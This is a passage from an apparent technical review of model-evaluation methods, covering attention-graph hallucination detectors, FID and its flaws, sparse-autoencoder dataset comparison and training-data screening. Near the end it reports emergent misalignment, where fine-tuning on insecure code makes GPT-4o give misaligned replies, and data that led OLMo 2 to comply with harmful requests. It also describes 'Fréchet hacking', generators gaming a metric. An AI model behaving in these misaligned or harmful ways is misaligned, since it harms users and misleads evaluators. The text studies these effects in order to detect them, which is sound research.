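Here d is the total weight of a token's outgoing edges. The penalty is smallest when each token spreads its attention evenly over its neighbours. A strongly negative value marks a bottleneck. In the last layer of all four models tested, hallucinated answers tended to have lower curvature than correct ones.

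Computing the penalty is slow for long texts, so the detector replaces curvature with four numbers per attention head that are faster to compute. Three are percentiles of d(u) + d(v), and the fourth is the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread evenly. A linear probe on these numbers had the highest AUROC in 13 of 16 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature. Jalilifard and colleagues report an average gain of about 3.4 points over their baselines. Measured against the better baseline in each case, the basic version's gain was about 1.3 points.

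It is unclear whether the easily computed numbers are a good proxy for curvature. The paper's derivation implies that evenly spread attention should give a small penalty and therefore higher curvature. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, hallucinated answers had both more evenly spread attention and lower curvature. Jalilifard and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a failure to share context from a lack of knowledge.

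### The gain over plain activations

Unlike these two studies, *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) compares its graphs with a probe on the model's activations. Its detector, CHARM, is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. Each node represents a token and holds that token's attention to itself and, in one version, its activations from layer 24. An edge joins two tokens if any head gives an attention weight above 0.05 between them, and it carries the weights from all heads and layers. The table gives AUROC.

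| Task | Best activation probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document (NQ) | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries (CNN) | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Facts about films | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Pronouns and gender bias (WinoBias) | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Arithmetic | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

The better version of CHARM beat the best probe by 1 to 4 points on every task, but which version was better depended on the task. In the first two tasks, the correct answer is in the text given to the model, so it matters what the model attended to. On news summaries, a simple classifier using the ratio of attention on the source to attention on the model's own words reached 0.744, only a point below CHARM.

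Frasca and colleagues also removed the edges and trained a similar network on the nodes alone. The AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on news summaries, but only from 0.817 (with activations from layer 32) to 0.806 on arithmetic, so most of the gain over the probe on arithmetic did not come from the edges.

CHARM itself adds only about a millisecond per answer. It used an average of 104 megabytes of memory on the document questions, and lowering the attention cutoff to 0.001 raised this to 1,177 megabytes without improving detection. Topological summaries take longer to compute, which Samaga and colleagues call the main limitation of their method.

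The attribution graphs that Zhao and colleagues use to check reasoning steps require far more computation, because a transcoder must first be trained for every layer of the model. Their gain over activation probes was also much larger, but the probes did unusually badly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56 on all three tasks. Those probes used activations averaged over a whole step, whereas Frasca and colleagues probed the token positions known to be most informative and scored 0.77 to 0.78 on arithmetic. The models and problems differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a better probe might have narrowed the gap.

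In the true-or-false logic problems, only 0.2% of steps were wrong. Zhao and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on these problems, but its average precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over all thresholds) was under 1%. On arithmetic, its average precision was 29%, compared with 6% for the best competing method.

### Whether signatures transfer between models

Samaga and colleagues trained their classifier on loops from Llama-3-8B and tested it on Vicuna-7B, and then did the reverse. The transferred classifiers beat the untrained attention score by 7% and 3%. This is weak evidence of a universal signature because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model.

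In contrast, the curvature results differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, hallucinated answers went with more diffuse attention. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, attention was no more diffuse than usual, but tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves, a pattern that was mostly reversed in Llama and Mistral. A detector that had learned Llama's pattern would therefore probably do badly on Phi-4. The linear probe also can't be moved between these two models unchanged, because it uses four numbers per head, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads while Phi-4 has 1,600.

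Transferring to a new task within one model is also difficult. When Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on document questions and tested it on news summaries, its AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.754 when trained on summaries. On the same transfer, an activation probe scored 0.634 and the simple attention ratio scored highest, at 0.686. In the reverse transfer, from summaries to questions, CHARM scored highest, at 0.655, and the ratio lowest, at 0.620.

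## Fréchet distance: scoring how far generated data lie from real data

Comparing image generators requires a distance that shrinks as their pictures get closer to real ones. Since 2017, the usual choice has been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A two-sample test on enough images would only confirm that the generated pictures differ from real ones, which someone training a generator already knows.

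### From features to one number

FID takes its features from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units at each of 64 positions, and averaging over the positions leaves 2,048 features per image. The researcher computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features for the real images (r) and for the generated ones (g). This amounts to describing each set by a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions. The score is

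FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result is the square of a Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, in the version that averages squared movements.

With a single feature, the covariance matrices are just the variances σ_r² and σ_g², and the formula reduces to

(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the score is 1 + 1 = 2.

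With several features, the score also depends on how they vary together. Suppose two features are independent in the real images, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the generated images, each feature has the same mean and standard deviation, but the two are always equal. The score is then 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17, even though each feature matches when compared separately.

The score does not show the direction of a difference. If real images have a standard deviation of 1, generated images with a standard deviation of 0.5 and generated images with a standard deviation of 1.5 both score 0.25, although the first set has too little variety and the second too much.

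The score also depends on the number of images. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and chance errors in estimating them push the score up. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared two separate samples of real CIFAR-10 images and got a score of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same sample size. The standard procedure on ImageNet compares 50,000 generated images with the whole training set. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced the generated images with the 50,000 real images of the validation set and got 1.68.

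### What the mean and covariance miss

A feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability and a standard normal feature both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The FID between them is therefore 0, although the first takes only two values and the second can take any real value.

Chen proves that every distribution with any spread has such a counterpart. If the distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is at Fréchet distance 0 from it. If it is Gaussian, applying the ±1 construction along each of its main directions, scaled to the standard deviation in that direction, gives a counterpart.

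Two different distributions with the same mean and covariance have an exact Fréchet distance of zero, so more data does not help tell them apart. Chen built a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as CIFAR-10 features. It scored 24.5 against real features with 2,000 images and 2.00 with 25,000, almost the same as real images scored against each other.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) replaces the Gaussian comparison with the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel statistic from the section on two-sample tests. Its usual kernel is k(a, b) = (a·b/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. With one feature, multiplying out the cube gives

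KID = 3(difference in E[x])² + 3(difference in E[x²])² + (difference in E[x³])²

The last term measures lopsidedness, which FID ignores. Suppose a feature equals 2 one time in five and −0.5 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so its FID against a standard normal feature is 0. But its average cube is 1.5, compared with 0 for the normal feature, so its KID is 1.5² = 2.25. The ±1 feature has an average cube of 0, the same as the normal feature, and its KID is also 0. It first differs from the normal feature in its average fourth power, which is 1 rather than 3, and the cubic kernel does not include fourth powers. KID's clearest advantage is that its standard estimate is not biased upward in small samples.

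Chen then exploited the blind spot with images, starting with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. Chen adjusted the pixels until the Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of 512 real ImageNet images. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while another 512 real images scored 58.6. KID was close to zero for both sets.

The comparison favours the noise because Chen fitted it to the same real images that served as the reference. Both scores are high because the samples are small. An ordinary generator would be unlikely to produce such noise by accident, but the experiment shows that a low FID does not guarantee recognisable pictures. The individual features still differed, since a more sensitive statistic computed on them separated the noise from the reference more clearly with the true labels than with any of 499 random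 shuffles of the labels.

### Features close to ImageNet classes

FID is limited by the features it compares, however well the distance is calculated. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out that Inception computes its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from these features in a single linear step. To find which parts of a picture influence FID, they added one generated image to 49,999 others and computed how sensitive FID was to each of that image's activations. For images of faces, the most influential regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception assigns these images to classes such as "bow tie" or "seat belt", and the influential region was where that object would be.

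If FID mostly reflects these classes, matching the classes alone should lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a face generator that they also trained on cats, cars, places and dogs. Without changing the generator, they weighted the images to minimise FID and drew 50,000 images according to the weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces, and by 42% to 72% across all five collections.

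The selected images looked no better, although an improvement of that size should be easy to see. As a check, the researchers computed the same distance on features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and it fell by only 4% to 11%. The selection lowered KID about as much as FID, as expected, since both use the same features.

The same thing can happen unintentionally. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Some developers build the discriminator on a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared one such GAN, Projected FastGAN, with StyleGAN2. The two had roughly equal FID, but Projected FastGAN's faces had visibly more distortions, and StyleGAN2 scored much better on the CLIP distance. They suspect that the pretrained discriminator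 taught Projected FastGAN to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the training photographs.

They still consider FID useful for spotting failed training runs, following a run's progress, and comparing small changes to one model. Their evidence is informal and comes from conversations with people who have trained thousands of generators.

### Comparisons with human raters

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, measured realism directly by showing more than 1,000 paid participants one image at a time and asking whether it was real or generated. The participants gave 207,000 answers about 41 generators trained on four image collections. The human error rate is the share of images people got wrong, so a more realistic generator has a higher rate.

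Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and about as often as GANs on the other, but GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often people were fooled. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied set of images, removed most of the disagreement between the scores and people's judgments. With the same extractor, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators nearly identically.

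Variety does not explain why FID disagrees with human judgments. People judged single images, while FID also rewards variety, so a diffusion model that makes realistic but repetitive images should get a worse FID than people's error rate on its images suggests. To test this explanation, Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a large GAN, was further from the variety of the real images than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID.

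Neither the human error rate nor the Fréchet distance can detect copying, so a generator that returned its training images would do very well on both. Stein and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 generators reproduced some training images almost exactly, but found no such copies on the three larger datasets.

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) reuses these error rates to compare extractors and proposes a score that needs no pretrained extractor. The method trains a small classifier for each generator to separate its images from real ones. Such classifiers are often accurate even when people can barely see a difference, so the score combines the accuracy with a measure of how much the classifier's decision depends on a typical pixel. The table shows the correlation of each score with the human error rate.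 The correlation should be strongly negative for a good score, because realistic images should have a small distance and a high error rate.

| Images | Generators | Fréchet, Inception | Fréchet, DINOv2 | Fréchet, SimCLRv2 | MMD, CLIP | Classifier per generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −0.96 | −0.77 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.37 | −0.76 | 0.52 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
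| Bedrooms | 7 | −0.15 | −0.93 | −0.54 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| Faces | 9 | −0.61 | −0.50 | 0.19 | −0.20 | −0.90 |

On ImageNet, generators with worse FIDs tended to fool people slightly more often. Training without labels is not enough to make an extractor suitable, since SimCLRv2 was trained that way and did badly. On faces, no pretrained extractor was reliable. With only nine generators, a correlation weaker than about −0.67 could plausibly be due to chance. The classifier's only clear advantage is on faces, while DINOv2 agreed better with people on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

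### Medical images

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated medical scans are better scored with an extractor trained on medical scans. They used 16 StyleGAN2 generators, four for each of four types of scan. They computed Fréchet distances with seven extractors trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Five medical specialists judged 20 images per generator, half of them real.

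The clearest disagreement was on CT scans of the liver. The specialists mistook 34% of the best generator's images for real ones, compared with 10% to 24% for the other three generators. All seven ImageNet extractors ranked that generator first, but three of the four RadImageNet extractors ranked it last, even though RadImageNet includes CT scans. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet distances put the four generators in the same order as radiologists who ranked them separately.

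The evidence is thinner than the paper's conclusions suggest. Five judges rated ten images from each generator, which gives only 50 judgements per generator. On the chest X-rays, the specialists' guesses did not match the radiologists' ranking, since the specialists mistook more images for real from the generator ranked third than from the one ranked second. Woodland and colleagues also describe the correlation between one ImageNet extractor, SwAV, and the specialists' ratings as significant, but it was 0.475 with p = 0.064, which misses their threshold of 0.05. The results are a good reason to check a specialised extractor against expert judgement before relying on it, but weaker support for preferring ImageNet extractors in medicine generally.

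### Training a generator on the score

For years developers lowered FID only indirectly, by keeping changes that improved it. Every term in the formula is differentiable, so in principle they could train a generator to minimize it directly. But a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, and one training step can handle only about a thousand.

Yang and colleagues keep running averages of the feature mean and covariance over many recent batches, compute the distance from those averages, and update the generator only through the images in the current batch. This lets them estimate the distance from many more images than each update uses. Training on estimates from single batches worsened the FID of their smallest test generator from 3.31 to 3.84, while training on the running averages improved it to 0.81. Their largest generators reached 0.72, less than half the 1.68 of real validation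 images, and made each image in one pass through the network.

To check whether the pictures had really become that good, they measured the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces. For each extractor φ they compute

ratio_φ = FD_φ(generated, training) / FD_φ(validation, training)

and then average the six ratios. Real validation images score exactly 1. The extractors are Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, a second CLIP-like network called SigLIP2, a more modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-v2, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The table gives FID and, after the slash, the six-extractor ratio.

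| Generator | Before | Trained on Inception distance | Trained on Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 2.29 / 6.87 | 0.72 / 4.86 | 0.77 / 1.89 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 / 8.39 | 0.72 / 6.01 | 0.76 / 2.45 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 / 7.66 | 0.72 / 10.18 | 0.75 / 2.65 |

The three generators with the record FID of 0.72 were still 5 to 10 times as far from the training images as real photographs were. For JiT-H, the ratio got worse while FID improved. The training also changed JiT-H from a generator that needed many passes per picture into a one-pass generator. That change alone cannot explain the worse ratio, because training on three extractors also produced a one-pass generator and cut the ratio to 2.65.

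Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine pictures of one class, and asked which grid looked more realistic. The participants preferred pictures from the newly trained generators to those from the original ones, but they still preferred real photographs to pictures from the best generator.

When Yang and colleagues deliberately trained on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times as high, one generator's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images got worse. They had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and the generator's six-extractor ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

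In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the problem in a simpler experiment. They froze a generator and trained a single noise pattern, added to all its images, to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They call this Fréchet hacking, and it also appeared gradually during normal training on the Inception distance. Over 25,000 steps of one run, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio, which was not used in training, got 8.5% worse.

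### Using more extractors, or one that keeps learning

Averaging over several extractors reduces the influence of any one network's blind spots, and training on three of them gave much better ratios than training on Inception alone. Part of that gain is circular, because those three make up half of the average. Gao and colleagues computed the ratio on the other three only. The best pMF-H generator had a ratio of 1.89 over all six extractors and 2.69 on the three it had not trained on. Its images were still much closer to real ones than before training (6.09), but not as close as the full average suggests.

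A generator can also learn to exploit the gaps in a fixed set of extractors. Gao and colleagues add an extractor that keeps learning during training. The method alternates between two steps, as in a GAN. The first updates the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance under the current extractors, and the second updates the new extractor to increase that distance, which reveals differences that the fixed networks miss.

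The learning extractor could increase the distance just by making its features larger. Multiplying all features by 10 multiplies the distance by 100 without revealing any new difference between the real and generated images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening, which transforms the features so that those of the real images always have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlations. Without whitening, training collapsed, and the FID of one generator rose to 10.69, compared with 1.00 for ordinary training on the three fixed extractors.

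With whitening, the ratio on the three held-out extractors improved from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L, a mid-sized generator, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for pMF-H. These ratios depend on extractors, so they share any weaknesses common to all the extractors.

### Comparing visual tokens

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, argue that recognition networks are the wrong source of features for scoring generated images. A classifier learns to ignore texture, sharpness and lighting so that it can recognise a cat in any photograph, but people notice these properties when they judge quality. Averaging the features over positions then hides local defects such as a malformed hand.

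They use a tokenizer instead, a network trained to compress pictures into short codes and rebuild them. Since it has to reproduce the picture, it has a reason to keep appearance as well as content. It turns each picture into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The researchers count how often each token occurs in the real and generated sets and compute the Hellinger distance between the two histograms:

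H = √(1 − sum over tokens v of √(p(v) · q(v)))

If a vocabulary has two tokens, and real images use each half the time while generated images use them 90% and 10% of the time, H is about 0.32. H ranges from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no token in common. The method does not assume a Gaussian distribution, so it avoids the ±1 problem. Token frequencies don't capture how tokens are arranged, so Jia and colleagues average this distance with a second one based on counts of neighbouring token pairs.

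When 1,000 images were distorted in ten increasing steps, for example by adding noise or shuffling blocks, the distance rose at every step. Two images with the same tokens and the same pairs of neighbouring tokens could still differ in their larger layout.

### Calibrated tests

FID has no built-in test of whether a gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce. Chen proposes ZID, a score that comes with a p-value. ZID measures the similarity of every pair of images in three ways, one based on ranks and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths. For each measure, it computes the total similarity within the reference set and within the generated set, and compares both totals with the values expected if the set labels were shuffled.

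If the generated images have shifted in feature space, both totals are higher than expected. If the generated images are bunched together, their own total tends to be too high and the reference total too low. ZID therefore computes a weighted sum and a difference of the two totals for each kind of similarity. It combines the resulting six numbers so that one extreme value is enough to raise the score, then shuffles the labels again to get the p-value. The sign of the differences shows whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which FID cannot show.

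Chen applied eight kinds of change to CIFAR-10 features, with 200 images in each set. ZID detected every kind at least 70% of the time, including the one that keeps the mean and covariance fixed. Each of the 12 competing methods almost always missed at least one kind, though more specialised methods often did better on the kinds of change they suit. When the generated set left out whole classes, FID detected the omission in 93% of runs on CIFAR-10 and ZID in 85%.

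The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has a setting that trades variety for fidelity. When the setting was tested at 1, 2, 4 and 8, FID, KID and ZID were all lowest at 2. The sign of ZID also indicated that the images varied too much at 1 and too little at 4 and 8.

The p-value is less useful for ranking generators, because ZID rejected equality of distributions for every generator that Chen compared with real CIFAR-10 images, always at the smallest p-value the number of shuffles allows.

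### The choice of reference images

The reference set affects the score as much as the extractor does, but researchers usually inherit it from earlier work. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) raised the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. This generally improved the pictures according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. Of the six reference sets they tested, FID also improved on two collections of faces, but it got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of varied photographs.

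They explain that FID can fall either because generated images look more like real ones, which they measure with precision, or because generated images cover more of the real variety, which they measure with recall. On faces, precision explained 95% to 99% of the variation in FID. On the three varied collections, recall explained 83% to 95%, more than precision did. When extra steps made images better but less varied, FID against a varied reference set rose.

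Switching to KID or DINOv2 features, the usual replacements, did not remove this dependence on the reference set. Lee and Pak recommend using FID with a narrow reference set such as faces, or reporting a measure of how concentrated the reference features are. By that measure, the two face collections differ clearly from the more varied ones, and this difference accounts for most of the result. The measure is less reliable for comparing the varied collections with each other. A set of AI-generated artistic pictures was less concentrated than COCO or ImageNet, so its FID should have risen more than theirs, but its trend fell between theirs and that of the faces.

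## Naming the differences between two data sets with sparse features

A low p-value indicates that two data sets differ, and a Fréchet distance measures how much, but neither identifies the difference. A developer who learns that a new chatbot's replies have shifted still has to read them to find out whether they became longer, ruder or more cautious. Other methods compare the data sets on thousands of individual features and list the ones that changed most.

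### Comparing unit by unit

Ramtoula and colleagues compare image collections one unit at a time. They sort each unit's activations into 1,000 bins and compute the earth mover's distance between the histograms of the two collections:

EMD = sum over bins k of |F_A(k) − F_B(k)|

F_A(k) is the share of collection A's activations that fall in bin k or a lower one. Suppose there are three bins, and A's activations split 50%, 30% and 20% across them, while B's split 20%, 30% and 50%. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for A and 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for B. They differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the distance is 0.6. The overall distance is a weighted sum of the distances for each unit.

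Adjusting the weights can make the distance mostly ignore a chosen attribute. Ramtoula and colleagues used celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat. For each attribute, they trained the weights to shrink the distance between photographs with and without it, while keeping the distances for the other 39 unchanged. The best version removed 95.5% of the distance for the chosen attribute and changed the others by 9.6% on average. With a Fréchet distance on the same network, where only whole layers can be reweighted, training removed 20.0% and changed the others by 16.7%.

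This requires labelled images for every attribute, so it can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to label. Inspecting the units that changed most doesn't solve the problem, because a unit usually doesn't match a human concept and may respond to several unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger, frozen network in terms that are easier to name. For an activation vector x, it computes

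a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The entries of a are called latents, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the latents)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest latents. The autoencoder has many more latents than x has entries, but only a few are active for any token. Each latent therefore tends to activate on something specific and recognisable, such as mentions of dogs.

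Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that do not, and ask it what distinguishes the two sets.

### From latents to a list of differences

Jiang and colleagues compare two sets of documents in six steps:

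1. Run every document through one language model, the reader, and its sparse autoencoder. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the documents.
2. Record each latent's highest activation over the document's tokens. If it is above zero, the latent fires on that document.
3. Compute the share of documents in each set on which each latent fires, and subtract one share from the other.
4. Take up to 200 latents with the largest gaps, ignoring gaps below 3 percentage points, and write new labels for them using the documents themselves.
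5. Ask a language model to merge the labels into at most ten hypotheses.
6. Ask a language model to check every document for each hypothesised property, and keep the hypotheses whose frequencies differ by more than 1 point.

For example, suppose a company compares 1,000 replies from its new chatbot with 1,000 from the old one:

| Label of the latent | New chatbot | Old chatbot | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
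| Asks the user for more detail | 42% | 12% | +30 |
| Presents information in a table | 8% | 25% | −17 |
| Mentions dogs | 3% | 3% | 0 |

The first two rows suggest that the new chatbot asks more questions and uses fewer tables. The third shows no change in how often dogs come up.

### How well it recovers known differences

Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, which Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They first tested it on sets with known differences, comparing descriptions of films from a single genre with descriptions of other films, and chatbot replies with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones. GPT-5 then scored how well the five latents with the largest gaps between the two sets matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

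The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. The top latent for a casual tone was about slang and informal speech, which matches. The top latent for an imaginative tone was about groups gathering to share stories, which GPT-5 scored as unrelated. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both sets and named the main difference itself, scoring 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The latents therefore had no clear advantage when the sets differed in one large way.

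Jiang and colleagues compared one chatbot with many others in two ways. One used latents, and the other had a language model describe the differences between replies to the same prompt and then summarise or cluster its descriptions. The hypotheses from latents showed larger differences on average, and more of them passed the check in step 6. When there were only two sets to compare, hypotheses from the two approaches passed about equally often.

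Generating hypotheses from latents also took fewer tokens. Comparing one chatbot with the others took 3.5 million tokens, versus 25 to 28 million for the language-model methods, because the reader processes each reply only once and the result can be reused in every comparison. Comparing two sets took about half as many tokens as the language-model methods. These figures exclude the check in step 6, which requires a language model to read every document again for each hypothesis, whichever method generated it.

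*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) disputes that latents are needed. It repeats the procedure with small changes, such as allowing 40 hypotheses instead of ten to match the output of its language-model method.

### Findings about Grok-4 and Tulu-3

Jiang and colleagues collected replies to 1,000 chat prompts from xAI's Grok-4 and nine other leading models. Grok-4 asked for more context 45.6 points more often than GPT-5, which asked second most often, and offered further help 46.3 points more often than GPT-5. The clustering baseline also found the difference in offers of help, with almost the same gap, but none of its hypotheses was specifically about asking for context.

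The latents can also show which properties occur together. Jiang and colleagues looked for latents that fire on a prompt and on its reply more often than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i, j) is the share of examples on which both latents fire. NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. If one latent fires on 20% of prompts, another on 5% of replies, and both on 4% of examples, NPMI is (log 4) / 3.22, or about 0.43.

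The researchers applied this to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the replies. When they read the examples, they found maths answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the data.

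They then wrote new prompts to see whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit. It used the phrase when a problem had several parts and featured a character, even in some coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not trained on this data, never used it. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because the new prompts tested what the model had learned.

### Comparing image collections

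*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to images. It feeds CLIP features into a sparse autoencoder and compares the whole distribution of each latent's activations, instead of only how often the latent fires. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. It labels each latent with the words closest to its direction in CLIP's feature space, chosen from a list of 20,000 common English words.

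One test of finding rare differences used pairs of photograph collections that mostly show the same thing. For example, both collections might mainly show dogs, with surfboards in a few pictures of one and motorcycles in a few of the other. Each method's score was the similarity between its description and the true label, measured with a separate text model. The latents scored 0.548. VisDiff, which captions a random sample of the images and asks a language model to compare the captions, scored 0.298 and took 5.4 hours, compared with 0.96 hours for the latents. VisDiff's scores also fell as the differing images became rarer, probably because a random sample often misses them.

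The labels are not very precise, with a similarity of 0.548. In a stricter test, the five proposed labels included the exact word only 23.9% of the time. The score was 0.41 on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs split into two halves, where the method gave "builder" when the answer was "building". Some misses are reasonable, such as "pasture" for a collection with more horses.

The autoencoder can't name a concept it has no latent for, so Flora and colleagues added a second method. It trains a small classifier on the CLIP features to separate the collections, captions the ten images the classifier rates most typical of each, and uses a language model to compare the captions. Combining three suggestions from the latents with two from the captions gave a score of 0.678.

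### Screening training data with a single direction

A developer who already knows which property matters can compare data along one direction in activation space instead of thousands of latents, which helps predict what fine-tuning will do to a model. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, traces part of this effect to one sparse latent. The latent responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and artificially activating it makes the model more likely to give misaligned replies.

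Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to screen data in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They find a direction v for a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy, and score each training example by the projection difference:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the training answer, y′ is the answer the model would give before training, and a is the average activation over an answer. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the training answer has activations (2, 3) and the model's own answer has (1, 1). The difference is (1, 2), so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and training on this example would push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer already had activations (2, 3), the difference and the score would be 0, and training on the example would not push the model towards the trait.

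*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection difference on four data sets, each half harmless and half misaligned. It also tested a simpler score, v · a(x, y), which skips the model's own answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simpler score, 142 seconds with the projection difference, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, which estimate how each example would change the model's weights.

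Both quick scores worked well when the training data resembled the conversations used to test for the trait. They were much less reliable on other data, and the simpler score sometimes failed completely to identify harmful examples among math solutions with mistakes.

The simpler score did best on a real collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the simpler score ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are low, so the experiment provides little evidence about data that would do serious harm.

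In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for the training data that made OLMo 2, an open model, comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The change appeared after the final training stage, which used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 of these requests, subtracted the activations of the refusals from those of the harmful answers, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched this direction, removed the top pairs and retrained the model. The table shows the share of test replies that were harmful, which was 7.63% with all the data.

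| Pairs removed | At random | Gradient method | Language-model judge | Activation direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |

The activation direction did best only with the largest removal, where it led the judge by 0.75 points. Results for random removal varied by 1.5 points, so this lead may be due to chance. Ranking all the pairs by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes finding the 150 prompts, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated about 3 million replies.

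### Wrong labels, missing concepts and chance

A latent's label can be wrong, because a language model inferred it from a few examples. Even if the label is correct, the latent's firing rate can be a misleading measure of how common the concept is. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that match its label, and a more specific latent fires instead. If a latent for animals does not fire on texts about dogs, a data set full of such texts could seem to contain few animals.

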